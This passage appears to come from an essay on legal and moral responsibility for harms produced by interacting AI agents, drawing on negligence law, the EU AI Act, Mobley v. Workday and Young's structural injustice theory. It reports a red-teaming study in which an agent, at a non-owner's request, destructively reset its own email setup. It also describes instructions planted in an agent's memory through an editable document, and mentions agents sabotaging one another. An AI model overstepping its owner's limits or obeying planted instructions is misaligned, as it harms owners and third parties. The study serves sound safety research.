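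The order of a chain also determines whose opinion counts. The last agent formally decides, but with the large models the agents agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the first agent's decision nearly always stood. Because the first agent had seen only the application, reordering the chain mostly changed whose independent judgement the others repeated, and a risk manager will naturally be stricter than a consumer advocate. However, Bajaj and colleagues say that the four roles gave much more similar approval rates when they worked alone. That is hard to reconcile with such complete deference, and they don't report those rates.

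The panel provides a clearer failure, because lenders want to tell good risks from bad ones. With the small model, the panel approved 95 per cent of applicants with low credit scores and 100 per cent of the rest. The same model in a chain approved 73 and 88 per cent, and a panel running on the large model approved 75 and 90 per cent. Switching either to a chain or to the larger model restored most of the ability to tell the two groups apart, so both the small model and the panel can reasonably be blamed.

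To test the strict claim that aligned systems form a misaligned whole, researchers must also set the targets in advance and try other models that meet the same targets. If the failure persists with all of these models but disappears when the arrangement changes, training models to meet those targets will not fix it.

| Case | Same models, different arrangement | Same arrangement, different models |
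|---|---|---|
| Nine agents on a shared service | A fee ends the overuse | Overuse continues with any agents that each do their best for their own user |
| Three employers sharing a hiring model | Separate models with independent errors cut the number rejected everywhere from 100 to 1 | The number stays at 100 with any shared model that has the same error rate |
| Loan panel with a small model | A chain tells good risks from bad ones better | So does a panel with a larger model |
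| AI consultancies | A single agent scores much higher for ethics | A newer model nearly closes the gap |

The shared service and the hiring model pass, but both are worked examples. They prove that such failures are possible if each model's target allows it to serve only its own user or make some mistakes. The loan panel and the consultancies are real experiments, but a better model also helped in both. Pricing is an intermediate case. Adding sellers lowers prices without any change in the software, but so does switching to a different learning method that also optimizes only for profit.

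In cases like these, where either change would reduce the harm, the test can show what each would achieve, but not whether the developer, the deployer or a regulator should make the change.

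## Who is responsible under present law and practice?

Courts usually make someone pay for a harm only if that person or company broke a duty and caused the harm by doing so. Young called this the *liability model*, and thought it unsuited to injustice that many people produce together. It can be applied to an agent that misbehaves because its owner was careless, but it is harder to apply to the council's hardship fund, where nobody seems to have broken a duty and no single letter caused the tenant to lose her flat. Regulators can impose duties before any harm occurs, but most of their rules for AI apply to one system or one company at a time.

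### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the *problem of many hands*.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out mechanical safeguards and responded poorly to early complaints. Nissenbaum also warned that people can use the computer as a scapegoat. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) expects companies to be tempted to make the same excuse by pointing to how independently their agents act.

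Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*. The engineers often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power or responsibility, and left them to whoever worked on the product before or after them. This is easy to do because companies assemble AI products from models, data and software that others made. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

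*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. Poor records make it hard to find out what went wrong, or even who could fix it. Better records would not solve everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may not know the risks of an AI system it uses: its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know about the risk themselves, or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact. In the last case, there is nothing to record until somebody uses the technologies together.

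One remedy is to make someone responsible for overseeing the whole system. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper about safety-critical AI, cites Thompson's proposal to create separate bodies with a duty of oversight. For the hardship fund, this might be an ombudsman who tracks waiting times and can order the council to change how it handles letters. Without such a body, the council and the assistants' developers can each treat the flood of letters and the resulting queue as the other's responsibility.

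### Five candidates for one failure

Responsibility can also be hard to assign because too many people could be blamed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts and control of their own virtual computers, then invited 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. In the first case they describe, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its entire email setup, and did so after she approved twice. The agent lost access to its email and its owner had to reinstall the software, but the secret remained in the online mailbox.

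Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for fault:

- the researcher who made the request;
- the agent that carried it out;
- the owner, who had not restricted who could give the agent instructions;
- the developers of the software framework, which let the agent run any command;
- the company that trained the model, which gave way under repeated requests.

They leave the choice open, and note that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach it differently. A court could not order the agent to pay, because an agent has no money or legal standing of its own. But any of the other four could have prevented the damage with little effort, so a court could at least decide which of them had been careless and divide the compensation among those who were. This case involves many hands but not ecosystem-level misalignment, because the agent plainly did the wrong thing for its owner.

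Tracing fault becomes harder when agents influence one another. In a later case, someone who did not own an agent planted instructions in its memory through a linked document that the outsider could keep editing. The agent then sent the link to a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had damaged its owner's files, that owner would have had to trace the cause through somebody else's agent to a person they had never dealt with, but there would still have been a wrongdoer to find.

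### What negligence requires

In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, people harmed by a stranger's carelessness usually sue for negligence. The person suing must prove four things:

- *duty*: the defendant owed them reasonable care;
- *breach*: the defendant did not take reasonable care;
- *causation*: they would not have suffered the harm without the breach, and harm of that kind was foreseeable;
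- *damage*: they suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

Suppose the tenant who lost her flat sues one of the other applicants. She would fail on breach, because sending a truthful request for help is not careless. She would also fail on causation, because she would have lost the flat even if that applicant had not written. The council's staff read about 200 letters a month, so each letter ahead of hers delayed her answer by less than four hours.

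If she sued a developer whose assistant wrote half the letters, she might be able to prove causation, since without those letters the council could have reached hers in time. She would still have to show that it was careless to release an assistant that writes truthful letters. She would also have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to make companies protect strangers from purely financial loss. Her best case may be against the council, which could have sorted the letters by urgency once it saw the queue growing. But courts also hesitate to impose a duty of care on public bodies over how they distribute money.

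So when every contributor has acted reasonably, the missing element is breach. But whether someone acted reasonably can depend on whose losses count. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution would have been smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent. On the shared online service with nine agents, sending a third request meant a gain of 1 for an agent's user and a loss of 24 for the other users, so sending it was careless by Hand's formula. The other users would still lose in court because the law does not generally require people to spare one another this kind of loss. If it did, every shop that won customers from a rival would have to compensate the rival.

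### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

Courts have found ways to help people who cannot prove which defendant harmed them. If several careless parties cause a single injury, many courts will hold each of them liable for all of it, a rule called *joint and several liability*. Whoever pays can then recover part of the money from the others. The victim doesn't have to work out each party's share, and can still collect from the others if one party is bankrupt.

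The Supreme Court of California went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had developed tumours, which she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a share of her loss equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

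*Market-share liability* would be easy to calculate for the hardship fund. If the tenant lost £10,000 and one developer's assistant had written 40 per cent of the letters, that developer would owe her £4,000. Its records might make its share easier to establish than the shares of the companies that made DES. But Sindell accused those companies of selling a dangerous product without testing it properly or warning people. Market-share liability divides the damages for a wrong among the companies that may have committed it, and no developer committed a wrong here. Courts have also been reluctant to use it for products that are not nearly identical, and different assistants may write quite different letters.

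An older English case comes closer to what the tenant needs. In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two neighbouring traders played loud organs to entertain visitors to a common, and a man living nearby asked the court to stop them. The judge reasoned that even if neither organ would have been unlawful on its own, the court could act against both traders because each knew what the other was doing. On that reasoning, a developer would be in a weaker position once the council had told it about the flood.

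The case concerned nuisance, which mainly protects people's enjoyment of land, so the tenant could not rely on it. The usual remedy is also an order to stop the conduct, which helps future tenants more than one who has already lost her flat. Extending the principle to AI would probably require a statute that makes the joint conduct itself unlawful, as New York has done for some rent-setting software.

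### Paying according to the power to prevent harm

Kolt proposes dividing liability differently. He thinks that relying on blame would let developers and deployers escape liability by pointing to their agents' autonomy. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, could make this worse. It tends to make people more liable for an agent's wrongs the more control they have over the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less.

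He would instead consider how well each company or person involved could have prevented the harm, and what money and technical skill they have to remedy it. Their ability to prevent it depends on whether they had information, such as safety test results, and whether they could change the agent's design or operation.

In the email case, this would point towards the company that trained the model and the developers of the framework, rather than an owner with little technical knowledge. In the hardship case, the assistants' developers could see how many letters their products were writing and could have made the assistants warn users about the queue. They also have money to pay compensation. An individual applicant could have done almost nothing about the wait. The council could have done the most to shorten it, but any compensation it paid would come out of a budget meant for tenants. The two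 criteria can therefore favour different parties, and Kolt does not give a formula for combining them.

The proposal could cover harm from interactions between agents, because a company may be able to prevent such harm even if its own contribution was small and reasonable. But Kolt uses the criteria to decide who should pay once liability is established, and takes the conditions for liability largely from agency law. These include carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and the foreseeability of the harm. Kolt thinks the foreseeability condition may not suit agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable. If courts kept it, the first people harmed by an unexpected interaction would probably get no compensation. If they dropped it, a company could have to pay for harm it had no way of preventing, which would undercut the reason for choosing that company. Kolt recognises that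 agents may collude or harm outsiders when they interact, but leaves the response to policymakers.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* offers a similar list for regulators: each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Including contribution would protect a rich developer whose assistant had written only a few of the letters. The paper would keep the company that uses the AI system mainly responsible. That works for a bank with a faulty lending model, but it would do little for the council, because its trouble came from systems that other people were using.

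Another possibility, proposed by legal scholars whom Shapira and colleagues cite, is for courts to use the doctrine of *unjust enrichment* to recover what a company gained unfairly at others' expense. This might suit the case of the two shops whose agents kept the price at 20, since the gain is easier to measure than the fault. Buyers would still have to convince a court that the profit was unjust as well as high.

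### European rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) assigns most duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system professionally. For high-risk uses, which include hiring and decisions about public benefits, the provider must manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and report serious incidents. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

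If the council were in the EU, a filter that judged tenants' claims would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The assistants that overwhelmed the council would not, because helping someone write a letter is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then usually give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. Component suppliers must agree in writing to share what the provider needs to meet its duties. These rules address the attitude that Widder and Nafus found by making it harder for each company to leave responsibility for harm to the next. They cover the companies that contribute to one product, but not separate products that affect one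 another once they are in use.

The Act also has rules about "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates. These may include harm that spreads through every company that builds on the model, so the rules could cover a monoculture based on one very large model, but they would not cover thousands of small models that make the same mistakes.

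A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act goes a little further and lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies a developer should consider. A developer could test for these before release, for example by running a pricing game. But the code still treats them as features of an individual model, so it would not cover failures that depend on which other models are present.

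The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely. Companies responsible for the same damage are each liable for all of it.

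This directive covers some harm caused by interactions between products. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. Suppose two self-driving cars, trained on incompatible rules like the models in the driving experiment, block an ambulance and a patient dies. The family could argue that a car is defective if it cannot give way safely alongside other makers' cars, even though each car follows its own rule perfectly. They would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect cars from different makers to give way safely together.

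The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so it does not apply to the hardship fund case. Losing a tenancy is not damage to the tenant's property, and the assistants were not defective. The directive does not cover discrimination either, so job applicants rejected by a shared hiring model would have to rely on other laws.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have given people suing over someone's fault access to evidence about high-risk systems, and let courts presume in some cases that the fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree. Interviewed in October for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian member of parliament Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying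 again. The directive would not have closed the gap for harms without fault, because claimants would still have had to establish fault.

### One supplier and hundreds of employers

The most important American case about shared AI systems is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. The companies rejected him every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Federal employment discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Mobley argued that the companies had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it.

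In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of *disparate impact* proceed. Under that doctrine, a selection method can be unlawful if it excludes a protected group at a much higher rate and the employer cannot justify it, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness, so a claim can succeed where a negligence claim would fail because everyone acted reasonably.

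Workday could argue that it is not an agent because employers cannot see or direct how its software reaches its recommendations. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control, since they can switch features off, overrule a recommendation or cancel the contract. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but Chang argues that this does not change the wording of the statute or the common law, on which Mobley's theory rests.

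In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants from across the country to join the age claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law and a federal disability law proceed. Workday denies discriminating and says its software does not make hiring decisions.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That month Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. It argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them, and that each employer configured the software differently and made its own decisions. It also pointed out that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed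 features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence by itself, because people who join such a case have usually been rejected many times, so their results are a poor guide to whether the features made rejection more likely. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

If Mobley's theory succeeds, it will cover one kind of ecosystem harm, in which a single supplier affects applicants to hundreds of employers. A court could then examine the combined pattern, which no employer can see from its own records. Two gaps would remain. First, different suppliers' models can make the same mistakes, and no single supplier would be the agent of all the employers. Second, the law protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and age, but the repeated failures in the census experiments fell on individuals rather than on racial groups. A person whom every employer rejects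 because of one bad game result would have no claim of this kind.

### Promises and proposals in Washington

The federal government's main recent step on AI safety is a set of voluntary promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

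These measures may make each company more careful, and an auditor's report could help someone prove that a company ignored a known danger. But they concern what happens inside each company and give nobody a right to compensation. They would address harm caused by models interacting only if the standards required companies to test their models alongside competitors' models, or to share what they learn about failures after release.

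Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The tenant is a third party because she had no dealings with the companies that made the other applicants' assistants. But making it easier to sue would not be enough for her unless the law also changed what she has to prove.

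The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would change more. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability rule could cover the Claude agents that sabotaged one another's work on a shared server, if they had damaged an outsider's program. It fits the hardship fund case poorly, because each assistant did what its developer and user intended, even though nobody intended the resulting queue.

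## How does structural injustice theory assign responsibility when no one is at fault?

Structural injustice theory gives a share of responsibility to everyone whose actions help produce an injustice, including people who have done nothing wrong. A negligence claim fails if all the defendants acted reasonably, but Iris Marion Young thought the people harmed could still justly ask others to help change their situation. Her fullest statement of the theory is *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which she left unfinished when she died in 2006.

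### Sandy and the garment workers

Young's best-known example is a fictional single mother called Sandy. In the version in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003), a developer buys the run-down building where Sandy rents a flat, and she has to leave. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer. An agent goes out of his way to help her. The few flats near the mall cost too much, and most of the others she could afford are on the far side of the city, so she uses her savings for a down payment on a car. The waiting time for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, but the landlord, like most, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She no longer has the money and may soon be homeless.

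Sandy has a steady job and has broken no rules. Young denies that her situation is bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because a city with a healthy economy and little non-profit housing will predictably have too few homes that people like Sandy can afford. But nobody set out to make her homeless, and the landlords, agents and developers all did what people in their positions normally do.

In Young's other main example, the people who contribute to the harm may live on different continents. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines. It ordered from an American importer, which passed the order to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which divided the work among smaller factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Workers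 in such chains may be only 13 or 14 and often work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season. Their wages are often less than 6 per cent of the price in the shop.

Unlike in Sandy's story, many people here are at fault. Many factory owners pay less than the legal minimum wage, and some workers who try to organise are beaten or killed. Young wants the people who do this punished. But owners can often truthfully say that they would go out of business if they paid more, and retailers usually have no legal responsibility for factories they don't own. Her theory is mainly about the responsibility that retailers, shoppers and governments still have after the obvious wrongdoers have been held to account.

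### What makes an injustice structural?

By "structure" Young means more than laws and institutions. McKeown, in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024), finds four features in her account, which the housing market illustrates:

- Structures limit or widen people's options. The bus routes were there before Sandy started looking for a flat.
- They place people in positions relative to one another, such as landlord and tenant.
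- They exist only in what people do. Families who move to the suburbs for better schools help to make those schools better, and leave the city's schools with less.
- They produce results that nobody intended.

According to Young, a structural injustice exists when actions within institutions combine to put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while enabling others to dominate or giving them plentiful resources. Deprivation means lacking the means to develop and use one's abilities. Since a threat is enough, Sandy suffers an injustice even if a friend lends her the deposit at the last minute. The definition also includes those who gain, and *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that other people benefit from the practices that left Sandy in trouble. Young does not object to structures merely because they limit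 people, since every structure does that.

Estlund has questioned whether "injustice" is the right word for structural harms. Bulgan and Gentile (2024), in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*, report that he compares these harms to natural disasters. Someone whose home is destroyed by an earthquake has suffered something terrible, but it would make no sense for her to resent anyone. Estlund keeps the concept of structural injustice but wants to distinguish more carefully between structures that are wrong and those that are merely bad. Young could reply that a housing market, unlike an earthquake, consists of what people do, and that they could act differently. This reply works only if they could in fact do so, which for most of them would require acting together.

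### Two models of responsibility

Under the liability model, someone is responsible for a harm if their action caused it, they acted voluntarily, and they knew enough about what they were doing. Young also includes strict liability, which does not require fault, as when one person's property accidentally damages another's. She thinks law and morality need this model, and she supplements it with a *social connection model*, under which everyone who contributes to the processes behind an injustice has a responsibility to work to remedy it.

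She distinguishes the two models by five features. Suppose a garment factory is rushing to finish an order, and its manager locks a fire exit to keep people at their machines. A fire breaks out and several workers die.

| Feature of the social connection model | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| It does not isolate | Finding the manager guilty usually clears the other suspects | The retailer and its customers still share responsibility |
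| It judges background conditions | An ordinary day at the factory is the acceptable baseline, and locking the exit departs from it | The low prices and rushed orders may themselves be unacceptable |
| It looks forward | The main aim is to punish the manager and compensate the families | The main aim is to change how the industry works |
| Responsibility is shared | The manager answers for what he did | Everyone who contributes is partly responsible, and nobody can separate out their own part |
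| Only collective action discharges it | The manager can serve his sentence alone | No retailer or shopper can change the industry alone |

The two outlooks differ in emphasis. A court may punish the manager partly to deter others, and people who want to change the industry have to study how it came to work this way. But Young thinks punishment alone achieves little here, because for each factory that shuts, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

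Young also distinguishes shared responsibility from collective responsibility, following the philosopher Larry May. A company can be collectively responsible even if none of its employees is, whereas shared responsibility belongs to each person in part. A shopper therefore can't leave it all to the retailer. She also can't fulfill her part just by buying her clothes elsewhere, because the factories would carry on without her. She has to join others in trying to change the rules, for instance by persuading her university to buy its sportswear from factories with better conditions. Young calls this political responsibility, although it need not involve a government.

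Young holds that the people who suffer the injustice share the responsibility too, though she does not blame them or anyone else. Garment workers have the most to gain from better factories and know the most about them, and some research suggests that inspection schemes run by employers without the workers' involvement often fail or even do harm. Workers who are not free to form unions can do their part only if people elsewhere support them.

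Young also had a practical reason to avoid blaming people. People who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, and in a long supply chain they can always find someone else to accuse. She thought they would be more willing to help if nobody called them guilty.

### Who should do how much?

Most people contribute to many unjust structures and can't work on all of them. Young thinks serious and long-lasting violations of basic rights call for more effort than lesser injustices, and she offers four considerations to help people decide what to do:

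- *Power*: people should concentrate on the injustices they can influence most. The officials who decide where developers may build have far more influence over Sandy's chances than someone buying a flat.
- *Privilege*: people who benefit from a structure can usually adapt to change without serious hardship. Affluent home buyers have little power as individuals, but they could afford to pay somewhat more so that a new building included cheap flats.
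- *Interest*: tenants have most to gain from change, and often the best idea of what would work.
- *Collective ability*: some people already belong to organisations that can act together. In 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy its staff's clothing from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

Young's 2003 lecture had listed "connection" instead of collective ability. Connection fits better as the reason people have any responsibility at all, since everyone who contributes to the injustice is connected to it.

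The considerations can conflict. Powerful people often gain most from keeping things as they are, so Young expects those with less power to put pressure on them. Privilege is also ambiguous. Barry and Macdonald point out in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* that sweatshops mostly supply the cheap end of the market. Poorer shoppers may therefore benefit most from sweatshops, although they can least afford to shop elsewhere. Young could answer that people's ability to adapt matters more than how much they have gained, but then "privilege" would mean little more than being well off.

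Young did not want to turn the considerations into a formula. In her usage, a duty specifies what people must do, whereas a responsibility specifies an outcome they should work towards and leaves the means up to them. This discretion makes it hard to say when somebody has done too little.

### Does neglect become blameworthy?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, doubts that Young's theory can do without guilt. She argues that a forward-looking responsibility becomes a ground for blame once someone has failed to act on it. If a shopper has a responsibility this year to help improve garment factories and does nothing, then next year she is guilty of having neglected it.

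Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli raise a similar objection in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2013), a review essay on the book. On Young's model, people seem to have weighty reasons to act now, but if they don't act, they will have no weightier reasons later. Barry and Ferracioli argue that this is both inconsistent and unfair. A government that had wasted its money on weapons could ask more prudent governments to pay for better working conditions, because they now have more capacity to help. The model also weakens the incentive to act, since anyone who waits long enough is no longer held to account for having failed to act. If Young instead holds people to account for twenty years of neglect, Barry and Ferracioli think her view comes much closer to the liability model.

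According to a review of *Responsibility for Justice*, Young did accept that people could be criticised for doing too little or for doing something ineffective. She expected them to answer to the public rather than to a court. But such criticism is hard to distinguish from blame when someone knew of an injustice, could easily have helped and never did.

Young could accept Nussbaum's point, that people can be blamed for neglecting a shared responsibility, and still keep her theory. Suppose two people buy the same shirts for ten years, and only one of them joins a campaign for safer factories. If buying the shirts makes people guilty, both are guilty, but if neglecting a shared responsibility does, only the one who didn't join the campaign is. The two models therefore still give different answers.

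A bigger problem is that she lets people choose what to do. Someone who has ignored every injustice for ten years has clearly failed, but someone who spent those years campaigning for cheap housing instead of safe factories may not have. Her theory can justify blame in the first case, but she doesn't say where to draw the line between the two.

### Could a wider kind of liability do the work?

Barry and Ferracioli also think Young rejected the liability model too quickly because she took a narrow view of causation. She wrote that someone can be held liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been less, without their action. Courts and legal theorists widely reject this requirement. For example, if two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

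Barry and Macdonald give the example of ten people who push a rock down a hill onto a car, when five could have done it. No single person's push was needed. Under a legal test called NESS, though, a person counts as a cause if they were a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Any five of the pushers could have moved the rock, but four could not. Each of the ten belongs to such a group of five, so all ten count as causes.

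The same test could apply to Sandy's building. Suppose the developer will convert it if at least 60 people want to buy flats there, and 100 do. The conversion would have gone ahead without any single buyer, but each still counts as a cause. For Barry and Macdonald, a person who causes a harm is liable only if they also fell short of some standard of care, which roughly means they could have foreseen the harm and avoided it without great sacrifice. A buyer who stayed away would lose a home without saving anyone's tenancy, so it is hard to call the purchase careless.

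Barry and Macdonald respond by widening what care requires. Companies already have a duty of due diligence to look for harm in their supply chains, so they can't use ignorance as an excuse. Barry and Macdonald also discuss two ideas from the legal scholar Gunther Teubner. Under network share liability, each member of a business network would pay for harm in proportion to its share of the network, much as market-share liability divides damages among drug makers. Under interface liability, members would have a duty to coordinate and would be liable for harm that better coordination could have prevented.

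A duty to coordinate is close to what Young wanted, and would carry sanctions. It suits companies with contracts, records and money better than it suits the 100 buyers, who may never have met. Wider liability could therefore replace much of Young's theory for retailers and developers, but less of it for their customers.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of "liability". Barry and Ferracioli mean being liable to bear some of the burden of fixing a problem, which need not involve blame, while Young often has blame in mind. Barry and Macdonald accept that people who do wrong may have an excuse, but they don't think following accepted rules shows that someone did nothing wrong, because what matters is what the rules ought to be.

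Barry and Macdonald also dispute Young's claim that blame discourages people from getting involved. Campaigners attacked Nike by name for conditions in its suppliers' factories, and ordinary shoppers became more interested in the issue. Pressure on individual companies also encouraged some of them to cooperate through the Fair Labor Association, which sets standards for factories, although Barry and Macdonald concede that such cooperation has been rare and usually falls well short of what is needed.

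The social connection model also has a gap, because Young never defined "contribute". If it means being a cause under the NESS test, Sandy's own search for a suburban flat may add to the demand that raises rents there. If it means making a measurable difference, hardly anyone contributes. Young thought it easy to identify a structure's participants, even if nobody can trace what each of them did to a particular victim. Barry and Macdonald reply that finding the limits of a worldwide structure is about as difficult as tracing causes through it, and that the liability model could also work with general classes of people, such as retailers. They also see no reason why it should be easier to work out who can change a structure than who produced it.

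In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin instead thinks people are responsible because unjust structures make them the agents they are, and so give them the power to transform those structures. On this view, a landlord is responsible because her position gives her a part in deciding how renting works, not because someone can trace her effect on Sandy. The view still needs an account of how much power each position gives.

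### Restoring blame for the powerful

A theory in which nobody is to blame may be too lenient toward people who could have prevented the harm. Barry and Ferracioli argue that Sandy's trouble is largely due to bad political choices, such as how much to spend on social housing and whether to let investors leave homes empty. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues that Young's model plays down Americans' collective guilt for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the war in Iraq.

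McKeown keeps Young's theory but adds an account of power. She rejects Young's claim that structures exist only in people's actions. A landlord has the power to evict a tenant before the two have ever met, because property law, the courts and the police support him. She compares this to a teacher's power over students, which comes from grades that parents, universities and employers take seriously. Some people in a structure have much more room to act than others, and how they use it affects whether the structure changes. McKeown therefore divides structural injustice into three types.

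| Type | Is the harm intended or foreseeable? | Could someone with power remedy it? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Neither | No, only a change to the whole social system would | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | Foreseeable, but perhaps not intended | Yes, but they fail to | Housing |
| Deliberate | Intended, because powerful agents benefit | Yes, but they keep it going | Sweatshops |

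In avoidable and deliberate cases, those who could remedy the injustice and don't are morally responsible, and may deserve blame. Ordinary people are not to blame, but they still have the political responsibility Young described. McKeown doubts that any case is purely structural. Even for climate change, her best candidate, she thinks companies and governments could do far more and may be blameworthy for not doing it.

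McKeown's evidence that housing injustice is avoidable comes from the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who studied evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, about 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer and 90 per cent of tenants do not. A programme that gave families legal help in the South Bronx from 2005 to 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. McKeown does not compare these families with similar ones who had no lawyer, so some of them might have kept their homes anyway. The programme is still good evidence that a city can reduce evictions, but legal help can't increase the number of cheap flats.

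McKeown accuses multinational garment companies of preserving sweatshops on purpose. She argues that they lobby governments, set weak standards for themselves and manipulate consumers because cheap labour keeps their profits high. But a company that lobbies against a higher minimum wage may only want low costs, and regard the workers' poverty as a side effect. Bulgan and Gentile report that the philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi thinks McKeown needs a fuller account of intention and foresight. Her distinction between avoidable and deliberate structural injustice does depend on such an account.

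Rossella De Bernardi questions whether the deliberate type of injustice is still structural if identifiable people could end it. Marin worries that McKeown's focus on powerful agents overlooks the structure and what less powerful people can do together. The housing example also presents a difficulty, because McKeown names landlords, along with the government, as having the power to change things, but says that no individual's action will change the housing market. One landlord can help her own tenants by lowering their rent, but she can't end the shortage. The government comes much closer to meeting McKeown's test.

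The political theorist Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, takes the opposite approach and defines structural injustice as injustice that nobody can trace to a culprit. She agrees with Young that politics should not ignore a harm just because it is untraceable. But she finds Young's theory too static, since an injustice can begin as structural and later become somebody's fault. If a city learned that legal help prevents most evictions and then abolished it to save a little money, it could no longer claim that nobody was at fault for the evictions that followed.

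### Starting from the person who needs help

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the British political philosopher David Miller asks who has *remedial responsibility*, a special responsibility to put a bad situation right. He lists six kinds of link that can give someone this responsibility: being morally to blame for the situation, being responsible for it without being to blame, having caused it, having benefited from it, being able to remedy it, and belonging to the same community as those who suffer.

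Causing the harm is only one of these links, so Miller does not depend on contribution as Young does. A city that could easily house Sandy may have to do so even if it played no part in the shortage. Miller also wants to make particular people or bodies responsible for acting, so that the victims aren't left waiting while everyone shares the responsibility. But he gives no fixed ranking of the links. In Sandy's case, the developer caused her eviction, the buyers of the new flats benefit from it, and the city can do the most to help, but people who agree on all of this could still disagree about which of them should help her.

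### What a structural account needs to show

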